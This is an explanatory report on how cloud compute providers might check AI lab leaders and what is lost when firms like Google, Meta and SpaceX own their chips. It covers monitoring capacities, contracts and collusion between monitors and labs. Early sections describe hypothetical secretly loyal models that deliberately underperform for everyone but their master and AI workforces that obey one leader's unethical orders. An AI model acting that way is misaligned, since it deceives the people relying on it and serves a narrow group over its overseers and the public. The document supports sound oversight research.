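# AI developers that own their own computing power: what checks them when no outside cloud company does

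## Why would an outside owner of computing power restrain an AI lab?

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Many AI companies rent it from another firm. Google, Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba and ByteDance, however, are integrated developers, which means they train frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) and own most of the compute they use.

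Whether an AI lab rents or owns its computing power matters to people who worry that its leaders might misuse its most powerful systems. If the lab rents, the staff of the company that owns the machines could in principle notice what the lab is doing with them and switch them off. An integrated developer, which owns its machines, lacks this outside check.

### Compute and how labs rent it

Training a large model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, using an enormous body of text and other data. This takes far more arithmetic than ordinary computers can handle. Developers use AI accelerators, chips that perform simple calculations in parallel, and link tens of thousands of them in one place for a single training run. Running a finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires computation, and a company that wants to run many copies at once needs hardware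 for all of them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, report that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010.

Few developers can afford to build facilities on this scale, so a rental market has developed. The provider buys the chips and supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network. The customer's engineers run their software on the chips remotely. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

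Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a frontier lab that rents computing power. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it cost to serve its customers. It has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and owes much of that regardless of how much it uses. One of its rented sites, Colossus 1, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX and holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (Axios, 2026, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*). Anthropic may not always rent, since it also plans data centres of its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

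### The danger the check is meant to meet

The worry is about the people who command AI systems, and it applies even if the systems do exactly what those people want. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy, and identify three risk factors.

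One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, while AI systems trained to obey one person would comply. This could happen without a plot if a lab replaced its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, and management rejected further ethical limits because they would slow the work. The system would then carry out legal but unethical orders, such as tampering with its successor.

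The tampering might produce the next risk factor, a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. A chief executive could direct obedient AI systems to build the disposition into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to later ones. Eventually an army or a ministry might buy one of those later models without knowing whom it served. In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought that instilling a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very hard because it took so much technical work. They worried that automated AI research would do that work and replace the human colleagues who might notice.

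The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, for instance in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Labs already use new models internally for months before the public gets them. Access will probably narrow further as models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use by arguing that it speeds up the work. Senior figures also influence how a lab divides its compute, and could direct more of it to their own projects.

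The three reinforce one another. Openly loyal systems can insert secret loyalties into other models, and a leader with exclusive access to the best research models can hide those loyalties from auditors who have weaker models. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately perform badly for everyone except its master.

All of this requires capabilities well beyond those of April 2025, as Forethought stressed. The first two risk factors become most serious only once governments or armed forces depend on the systems. A more ordinary reason to watch lab leaders in particular is that they have authority over the staff who would otherwise catch them, and automation leaves fewer of those staff.

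Training a secretly loyal model takes accelerators, and so does running an AI workforce of millions. If another company owns the accelerators, someone the lab's chief executive cannot dismiss controls a supply that the plan needs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not rely on this argument; they group their remedies by what developers, governments and independent actors can do.

### What a compute provider could do

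*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a provider's possible role. It proposes that compute providers help regulate AI by acting as intermediaries between governments and developers, with duties similar to those of banks, which must identify their clients, keep records and block certain payments. It describes four capacities in which providers could do this.

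*Securing* means protecting the model's weights and data from theft, for example with guards, firewalls and up-to-date chip software. *Record keeping* means retaining information about who used how much hardware and when. If an AI system later caused a large financial loss, investigators could use the records to trace it to its developer. *Verifying* means checking a developer's claims about how it used the hardware. If a developer said it had trained several small models, the provider would check whether the pattern of use looked more like one large model. *Enforcing* means limiting or withdrawing access. For instance, a provider could withhold the chips for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

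These capacities are not equally useful against a lab's own leaders. Securing does little to stop a chief executive who controls access, so it mostly addresses other dangers. The outside check depends on the other three capacities, which depend on what the provider can see.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Chips reserved, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify it |
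| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it |
| The customer's code and data | Training text, model design | Normally no, by design |

A provider can probably work out the type of workload from the first three rows. Heim and colleagues describe a frontier training run as occupying tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to the outside world. Serving a model to users looks different. In one experiment they cite, software trained on measurements from an MIT computing cluster distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. That result may overstate how well the method works, because researchers in this field mostly generated the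 test workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. An error rate of 5% could also be too high for anyone who has to report a customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a workload, though this would probably slow it down.

The amount of compute is easier to estimate. A provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use and the fraction of peak speed that they actually reach. For example, 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days at 34% of peak. That exceeds the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report a training run. A provider that doesn't know how a customer divided the time among different jobs can calculate only an upper limit for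 any one of them, but that is enough to identify the few customers that could be training a frontier model.

Without access to code and data, a provider cannot tell what the training data contained, how the model is designed or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. This gap is serious for the dangers above. Training a model to be secretly loyal to one person may take the same number of chips and days as training an honest one, and a chief executive's private use of a model could look like ordinary research. The provider has a better chance of noticing a large training run that the lab has kept secret.

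Providers deliberately avoid seeing customers' data, since few businesses would rent from a company that read their files. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, distinguishes technical barriers, chiefly encryption, from policies that limit providers' access. One technical barrier, confidential computing, keeps code and data private in protected areas inside a chip. It might eventually help with oversight as well, because a customer could use it to prove one fact about a workload, such as which test it ran, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered the technique promising but unproven in commercial use.

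Providers might instead look for suspicious patterns. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses automated alerts for unusual bursts of computation, which might expose a customer using AI to search for software vulnerabilities. But heavy use may not remain unusual enough to stand out, and a frontier lab would be an especially hard case because heavy use is its normal business.

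### The three elements of the check

To restrain a lab's leaders, a compute owner needs independent knowledge of what the lab is doing, the power to refuse, and interests different from the lab's. An owner with the power to refuse has little reason to use it if it shares the lab's aims or doesn't know what the lab is doing.

Independent knowledge is knowledge that does not depend on what the lab says about itself. A provider has some from billing records and hardware measurements, which show the size and kind of the work but very little about its purpose.

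The power to refuse service is the strongest part of the case that an outside owner would restrain an AI lab. Egan and Heim write that a provider can restrict or end remote access to compute at any stage, whereas a government cannot call back a chip once it has left the country. A provider is physically able to cut off access, but its contract may not allow it, and the terms can be unclear. After SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that the company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, observed that the press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that Musk would presumably decide alone what counted as harm.

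Ordinary cancellation would be slower. Musk said the lease ran for 180 days and could then be cancelled with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found longer terms in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, which rule out giving notice before January 2027. An owner who had to wait out a notice period could not stop a training run already under way.

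A difference between the owner's interests and the lab's is the hardest element to establish. A cloud company has its own shareholders and reputation, and would gain nothing obvious from another firm's coup. But it also wants the lab's money. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will come to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which gives SpaceX a reason not to look too closely at what Anthropic does. SpaceX also has its own AI lab, so cutting off Anthropic might serve to weaken a competitor. Heim and colleagues saw unusually strong incentives for a provider and a developer to collude on false reports when they are close partners or the same firm.

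The usual example of a compute owner's leverage is Microsoft's part in the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and supplied its compute. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to staff who wanted to follow. Altman was back within five days, so the leverage helped the lab's leader against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

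The outside check is therefore mostly an inference that whoever owns the machines could stop a dangerous project, and so might. No cloud company is known to have accepted a duty to watch for abuse of power by the leaders of a lab it serves. Musk claimed in his statement a right, which its holder need not use, and he mentioned harm done by Anthropic's AI but not misconduct by Anthropic's executives. US law did not fill the gap either when researchers examined it. Egan and Heim found in 2023 that American providers did not even have to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced compute. A year later Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to require a provider to halt a foreign customer's frontier training run because of possible future misuse, and the existing powers did not cover domestic developers at all.

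### Lab insiders and controllers

"The leaders of a lab" can mean two groups. Lab insiders are the leaders and senior staff of the unit that builds the models. The controller is the person or group with the final say over the whole firm, usually through voting shares. Google DeepMind's insiders, for example, run a laboratory inside a much larger company, Alphabet, and answer to people above them.

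In an independent lab, the two groups may be mostly the same people. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders, including the chief executive and the president, would hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters after the public offering. The overlap is incomplete because a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board.

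An outside compute owner could in principle refuse to serve both the person who controls an AI lab and insiders who misuse its compute. When a developer owns its own compute, the controller can still cut off those insiders, but the people who run the data centres also work for the controller.

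## Which AI developers own their computing power, and how completely?

The compute a firm owns can differ from the compute its AI lab uses. Google owns about three times as much compute as its lab, Google DeepMind, uses. Meta owns one of the largest fleets of AI chips in the world and rents more. Such a firm could still face an outside check only if another company owns machines that the lab cannot do without.

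### Compute owned and compute used

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American labs had in December 2025 for research, training and serving users.

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the number from electricity capacity, spending and chip sales. It converts different AI chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. A seventh-generation TPU (tensor processing unit, the accelerator that Google designs for itself) counts as about 2.3 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The unit does not account for differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for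 training.

Each estimate combines several uncertain inputs. Epoch AI assigns each input a range of plausible values, draws from those ranges many times and calculates a total for each draw. Its central estimate is the median of these totals, and its reported interval contains 90% of them.

The table below gives compute in millions of H100e at the end of 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets. The rental columns also cover deals made in 2026.

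| Firm and lab | Owned by the firm | Used by the lab | Rented in | Rented out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Nvidia chips from SpaceX | Yes, on a very large scale, including to Anthropic |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 0.09 (0–0.28), with much more contracted | Planned in July 2026 |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | 0.55 (0.55–0.71) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | A little, probably from Oracle | Since May 2026, to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI |
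| Microsoft | Among the four largest owners | No estimate | From smaller cloud companies | Yes, including to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amazon | Among the four largest owners | No estimate | No estimate | Yes, including to Anthropic |
| Alibaba | No separate estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Yes, through its cloud business |
| ByteDance | No separate estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Yes, through its cloud business |
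| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nearly all, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | No |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Nearly all, chiefly from Amazon and Google in 2025 | No |

The SpaceX ownership figure covers only its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee, which hold nearly all its AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher median, 635,000 H100e, for the computing power the lab uses.

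The gaps for Microsoft and Amazon matter less than those for the Chinese firms, because Epoch AI judges the internal labs at Google and Meta to be much more advanced than those at Microsoft or Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives only a combined figure for Chinese companies, which owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips sold worldwide, or about one million H100e. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's data therefore do not show whether Alibaba or ByteDance owns most of the compute it uses.

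### The labs' shares of their parents' chips

Google does not publish DeepMind's allocation, so Epoch AI builds it up in steps. Google owned chips worth 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, three quarters of that in TPUs. Some had not yet reached a data centre or were still awaiting installation. Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running. Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, its rental business, and the other half served Google itself. DeepMind has a claim on both halves, because Google Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI gives the lab 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

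DeepMind's fraction = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

DeepMind's compute = 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

DeepMind therefore had the use of about 46% of Google's working chips, or 32% of all the chips Google owned. If Google's total is held at its median, the interval for DeepMind's compute corresponds to 20% to 51% of the chips owned.

The two percentages for DeepMind's share of each half are the weakest inputs, and Epoch AI says both involve significant guesswork, though it has some indirect evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget item that consists mostly of shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone uses roughly 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with the finance chief's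 statement, because training and the consumer versions of Gemini would together leave little compute for Google's other internal uses.

A similar calculation for Meta starts from the 2.31 million H100e it owned, of which about 1.72 million were running. Meta Superintelligence Labs shares these chips with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes that the lab gets 52% of the working chips, or about 890,000 H100e, and calls this assumption "pretty rough". That is 39% of all the chips Meta owned, with a range of roughly 23% to 66%. Epoch AI also counts 91,000 H100e that Meta probably rented, and its median estimate with those included is 996,000, equal to 43% of what Meta owned.

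These percentages show how each parent company divided its chips at one moment, and the company can change that division. Meta's recommenders are large neural networks that also run on accelerators, so Meta's controller could move many of those chips to the lab. Chips that a firm has rented to outsiders are harder to move because the firm is bound by contract. Google's leaders therefore can't freely redirect all of the five million H100e that Google owns, but they could still supply a lab of about OpenAI's size.

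### Meta as a tenant

Epoch AI estimates that Meta rented about 9% of its lab's compute at the end of 2025, though it may have rented none. Meta had already signed contracts to rent far more.

| Provider | Size of the deal | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Six years |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | To the end of 2031 |
| Oracle | Reportedly $20 billion | Undisclosed |
| Nebius | $3 billion | Five years |
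| Crusoe | About 1.6 gigawatts of computing power | Signed in June 2026 |
| Crux AI | About 375 megawatts of Google's TPUs | Five years, still under negotiation in December 2026 |

The first four deals date from 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they would together cost Meta $7–8 billion a year at full delivery. At Epoch's estimated price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, about three quarters of what the lab had from Meta's own fleet in December 2025. Delivery was slow at first, and CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 imply that Meta was paying at most a third of the full rate.

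The 2026 deals are larger. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) reports sites in Texas and Missouri. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia chips in late 2025, about 945 H100e per megawatt, 1.6 gigawatts would power 1.5 million H100e if all the power went to computing equipment. Crux AI is a venture backed by Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta was also close to a separate contract with Google Cloud, possibly worth tens of billions of dollars.

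Meta is also expanding its own data centres, so this doesn't prove that it will soon rent most of the computing power it uses. But the description of Meta as owning most of its computing power may be less accurate in 2027 than in 2025.

The companies that rent computing power to Meta are in a weak position to restrain it. Meta can choose which work to send them, so an executive who wanted to hide a training run could put it on Meta's own machines and use the rented ones for routine tasks. Each provider would see only the jobs on its own chips, and if one refused to continue, Meta could move the work to its own machines or to another provider. Anthropic and OpenAI can also spread their work among several providers, but they have hardly any machines of their own to move it to.

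Meta may also rent computing power to others. In July 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) described plans for a cloud business, again based on Bloomberg's reporting. Two weeks later, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) named Meta as the prospective supplier.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX came closest to complete integration in 2025. Its lab, SpaceXAI, was previously the independent company xAI. Epoch AI assumes that the lab had sole use of Colossus 1 and 2 until Anthropic's lease began in May 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips.

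The lease soon expanded beyond Colossus 1. By June, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips across both sites. Cape Fear Advisors found that by October the companies had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion, under terms running into 2029. Either side can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so the first could end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May.

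Google, the other large tenant, pays SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 under a June 2026 contract, as reported in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* says that the contract covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips and that either party can end it on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. Google was already paying by late November, when Musk said that it wanted more (Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). So even the world's largest owner of AI chips has an outside supplier, though for a narrow purpose. In INDmoney's *How SpaceX’s AI Problem Became A $26B Google and Anthropic Deal*, a Google Cloud spokesperson calls the deal "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, a product for businesses. The chips amount to about 280,000 H100e, less than 6% of the computing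 power Google owned at the end of 2025.

SpaceX may have around 600,000 H100e left for its own lab, SpaceXAI, or a little over 40% of the Colossus fleet, which Epoch AI put at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. This estimate subtracts about 280,000 for Colossus 1, another 280,000 for Google's chips, and 250,000 for Anthropic's June contract, assuming that contract included about 100,000 newer chips at Colossus 2, each worth 2.5 H100e. Anthropic's larger October contract probably takes more, but construction is adding new chips, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

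SpaceXAI's small share of the fleet does not make it dependent on anyone. Tenants have no control over the chips SpaceX keeps, which include the ones it most needs. According to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026), Grok 5, the lab's next model, was training at Colossus 2 while Anthropic rented capacity there. SpaceX can also take back within months most of the capacity it rents out. Musk wrote in May, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that SpaceX had asked for the short rental term and "might need it back" if compute became very scarce.

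Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A tenant that pays this much has some influence over its supplier, but is more likely to use it to get better terms than to ask what SpaceXAI is training.

### Google and its lab's competitors

Google has promised its chips to outsiders for much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use several gigawatts of new TPU capacity from 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. By November Anthropic owed at least $121.3 billion to Google whether or not it used the capacity, as well as $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

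SemiAnalysis regards these sales as a serious mistake for DeepMind. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic rents from Google Cloud. In their view, Meta and SpaceX rent out spare capacity in ways that let them reclaim it for their researchers, while Google signed long contracts with its lab's strongest competitors and has no prospect of getting the chips back. Another SemiAnalysis article, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), forecasts that Anthropic will use more TPUs than DeepMind by 2029.

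Google says it serves many customers by design. When asked why it sold compute to a competitor of Gemini, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said this followed from being a "platform company". Lightsource's *Google sold Anthropic a million TPUs* quotes Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, telling analysts that the company was "supply constrained" across its services, DeepMind and the cloud.

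There is good evidence of a chip shortage inside Google. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* draws on Bloomberg's reporting that DeepMind's researchers were waiting for chips and that some had left as chips became harder to get. The evidence that outside sales crippled the lab is much weaker. Kan and colleagues also blame a slow and timid company culture, and they don't show how many chips DeepMind would have received without the sales. By Epoch AI's median estimates, only OpenAI had more computing power than DeepMind at the end of 2025. The article gave DeepMind essentially no chance of producing a leading model again, but by December 2026 Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models.

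These contracts reduce how much compute Google's leaders can give DeepMind without breaking a promise to a customer. But they do not let Anthropic see what DeepMind does with the rest or give Anthropic any right to object to it.

### Suppliers outside an integrated firm

A developer that rented no computing power would still need other companies to grow. It would have to buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, which rely on factories called foundries to make the chips they design. It would also need electricity and, often, outside money.

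Nvidia supplies nearly all of the chips at Colossus, about 80% of Meta's fleet, and only a quarter of Google's. Its competitor AMD supplies the rest of Meta's. Google designs its TPUs with help from Broadcom, another chip company, and depends on foundries to make them.

A refusal to sell chips to a developer would hurt it quickly because the industry is growing so fast. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a firm that would otherwise have kept pace had received no new chips that year, it would have ended the year with a third of the compute it could have had. After several years without new chips, it would be far behind.

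The same refusal would not affect chips already installed. Unlike a cloud provider, a chip designer sells the hardware outright, so it ordinarily has no records of what the customer runs and no way to shut it down. Installed fleets are also much larger than a dangerous project might require. The example run of 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which passed the old US reporting threshold, would occupy less than 4% of DeepMind's compute in December 2025.

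An electricity company is the exception, since it could stop installed chips by cutting off their power. It knows how much power a site draws but nothing about individual computing jobs. Its contracts and legal duties generally oblige it to serve customers who pay. Cutting off a data centre would also stop everything else running there, such as Facebook's recommendation systems or the work of another firm renting space. An owner with its own generators could keep its chips running without the electricity company.

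Lenders and outside investors can have a legal claim to an integrated developer's machines. Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company controls them, without strictly testing legal ownership. It notes that outside investors share ownership of some of the former xAI's data centres and will share ownership of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. A firm may also own its chips outright but pledge them as security for a loan.

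What those investors can do depends on their contracts. A lender can typically seize the collateral if the borrower misses payments or breaks the terms of the loan. A chief executive could train a secretly loyal model without giving the lender that right, unless the terms covered such conduct. Lenders follow a borrower's finances, and joint owners of a building may know its power use and construction schedule, but neither normally inspects the work done on the chips.

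Financiers have the most influence before they commit the money. Anthropic is not an integrated developer, but its expansion shows how much can depend on that commitment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's TPU leases and planned data centres. A further $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

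The richest integrated firms have needed lenders less because they could pay for data centres out of profits, but that is changing. Epoch AI found that by May 2026 capital spending was absorbing most of the leading hyperscalers' operating profits. *'The Gang's All Here' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Amazon spent $42 billion more than its business brought in over the year to September, and that it planned to spend more in 2027. The more these firms borrow, the better placed lenders will be to set conditions, though lenders usually care most about being repaid.

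## What is lost when the compute owner and the lab are one firm?

An outside cloud company's check on a developer has three elements: knowledge of who uses the chips and for how long, the power to refuse service, and interests that differ from the developer's. When the owner and the lab are one firm, knowledge survives best, because the firm still keeps those records. The power to refuse passes to the firm's own management, and most of the difference in interests disappears.

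### What the firm still knows

Any firm with hundreds of thousands of accelerators has to divide them among its teams and notice when machines fail, so it needs much the same usage records as a cloud company. Heim and colleagues treat firms that supply computing power mainly to themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers too. They also want any oversight scheme to prevent a company from avoiding oversight by classing its use as internal or not listing itself as a customer.

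A parent company may even see more than a cloud company does. Alphabet needs no outsider's permission to inspect Google DeepMind's code and training data, both of which inspectors looking for a secret loyalty would want to see, while cloud companies promise not to open their customers' files. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), an influential work on why firms merge, assumes that a merger by itself makes nothing new visible, so a firm that can audit a subsidiary could also have audited the same business as a separate company. On that assumption, a cloud contract could in principle give the provider as good a view of a lab as a parent has.

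However, the knowledge is less independent in an integrated firm, because an executive in charge of both the lab and the data centres could order staff to relabel a job or limit who sees the logs. A lab that rents has no authority over the staff who keep its provider's billing records.

### Who can refuse

Grossman and Hart divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves open. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In one of their examples, a publisher hires a printer to make a fixed number of copies. If the publisher later wants another print run and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

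How much a cloud company can refuse therefore depends on which rights it gave up in its contract, and a long lease with a notice period gives up many. An integrated firm has no such contract with itself, so whoever controls it holds both the rights a customer would have bought and the rights a provider would have kept.

A data-centre manager at such a firm might refuse a request from the lab, but the refusal lasts only as long as their common superiors support it. Those superiors could promise not to interfere, but Grossman and Hart explain why such a promise is weak. Residual rights concern situations that nobody could describe in advance, so no enforceable contract can list the occasions on which the owner will hold back. Grossman and Hart were writing about how a merger can damage managers' incentives, not about preventing the misuse of AI, but the difficulty is similar, because a controller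 who gives the data-centre division a veto over training runs can ordinarily take it back.

The controller may also be unwilling to give the veto. Dessein and Holden (2021) model hierarchies in which people enjoy making decisions for its own sake. Superiors then keep decisions they should delegate, and this tendency is strongest at the top.

Control over machines also brings control over the people who work with them. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) treat ownership of an asset as simply the power to exclude others from it. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that one rich customer values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. The chef's third would be only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can ignore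 the skipper, who is easy to replace, and gets half of the 240, which is enough to cover the cost of learning.

Staff have a reason to please whoever decides whether they keep access to the equipment they need. Engineers in a cloud company's data centre depend on that company, whereas those in an integrated firm's data centre ultimately depend on the same controller as the lab's researchers.

### Why monitors may stay silent

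Heim and colleagues warn that a compute provider and its own lab have a financial incentive to collude on false reports to a government, since both gain from rapid progress in AI. If a regulator asked Google's data-centre staff to confirm what Google's AI lab had declared about a training run, both answers would come from the company under investigation.

They call for extra outside scrutiny of these arrangements and for rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of the developers they serve. Their suggestions include whistleblower schemes, operating licences and antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. They note that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may do business on it. They base their warning on incentives and give no example of such collusion. They apply it to partnerships between separate firms as well as to integrated firms, naming OpenAI's ties with Microsoft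 and Anthropic's with Amazon alongside Google.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines why someone whose job is to watch a colleague might cover for that colleague. It describes an organisation with a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the agent's work than the principal can. A supervisor on a fixed salary, with nothing else to gain, has no reason to lie. But an agent who fears a bad report can offer the supervisor something for a good one. In an extreme case, where the principal has no other evidence about the quality of the work, these hidden rewards make the supervisor useless.

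The rewards are seldom money, because it is too easy to use as evidence. Workers avoid making trouble for a foreman who defends them, and defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Such exchanges depend on trust, so they become easier the longer the two sides know each other. Tirole concludes that reports may be more distorted in integrated organisations than in separate ones. This could help explain why large organisations rotate supervisors and hire outside consultants, who have little time to form such ties.

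In this argument, integration means a long relationship, whether or not one company owns the other. By that measure, a cloud company that serves the same lab for six years is partly integrated with it. The multi-year contracts that Anthropic and Meta have signed may therefore also weaken their providers' independence.

Collusion doesn't require a bargain. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that a monitor may keep quiet if it expects to gain from a continuing relationship and the person it watches can credibly threaten that gain. The head of a prized lab could hold such a threat over a data-centre manager who wants a promotion, as could a large customer over a cloud company.

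Company auditors face the same pressure. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost money but don't collude. In the model, shareholders may do best to order external audits at random, and punishing a dishonest manager more harshly leads the manager to offer the auditor a larger bribe. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless even when penalties for fraud are very stiff.

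Insiders usually have better information, which can offset this weakness. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, notes that auditors inside Japanese companies are often thought to know a lot about the managers but to struggle to stay independent of them. In the paper's main model, auditing does more good when it is more likely to produce proof and when collusion is harder to arrange. *Collusion, shading, internal and external auditing in the simple hierarchical agency* (Suzuki, 2025) also compares the fixed costs of internal and external auditors.

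Good records can limit the damage from collusion. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) restates Tirole's finding that a supervisor is still worth employing if the information is "hard", meaning that it can be hidden but can be verified if revealed, and if secret rewards are costly to arrange. A log showing that 60,000 chips ran an undeclared job for three months would be fairly hard information, unlike an engineer's suspicion about the purpose of an ordinary-looking job.

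### An invented example

A monitor who is free to speak can be more useful than one who sees much more but has to stay quiet. The invented numbers below show how.

Suppose the head of a lab misuses the firm's compute. An internal monitor has a 90% chance of noticing, but only a 30% chance of being free to report it, because the head can usually silence the monitor. The chance of a report is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or 27%.

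If the firm adds a second, equally observant internal monitor, the chance that at least one of the two notices rises to 0.99. But the same boss silences both on the same occasions, so the chance that they are free to speak stays at 0.3, and the chance of a report is 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297. Adding more such monitors could not raise it above 0.3.

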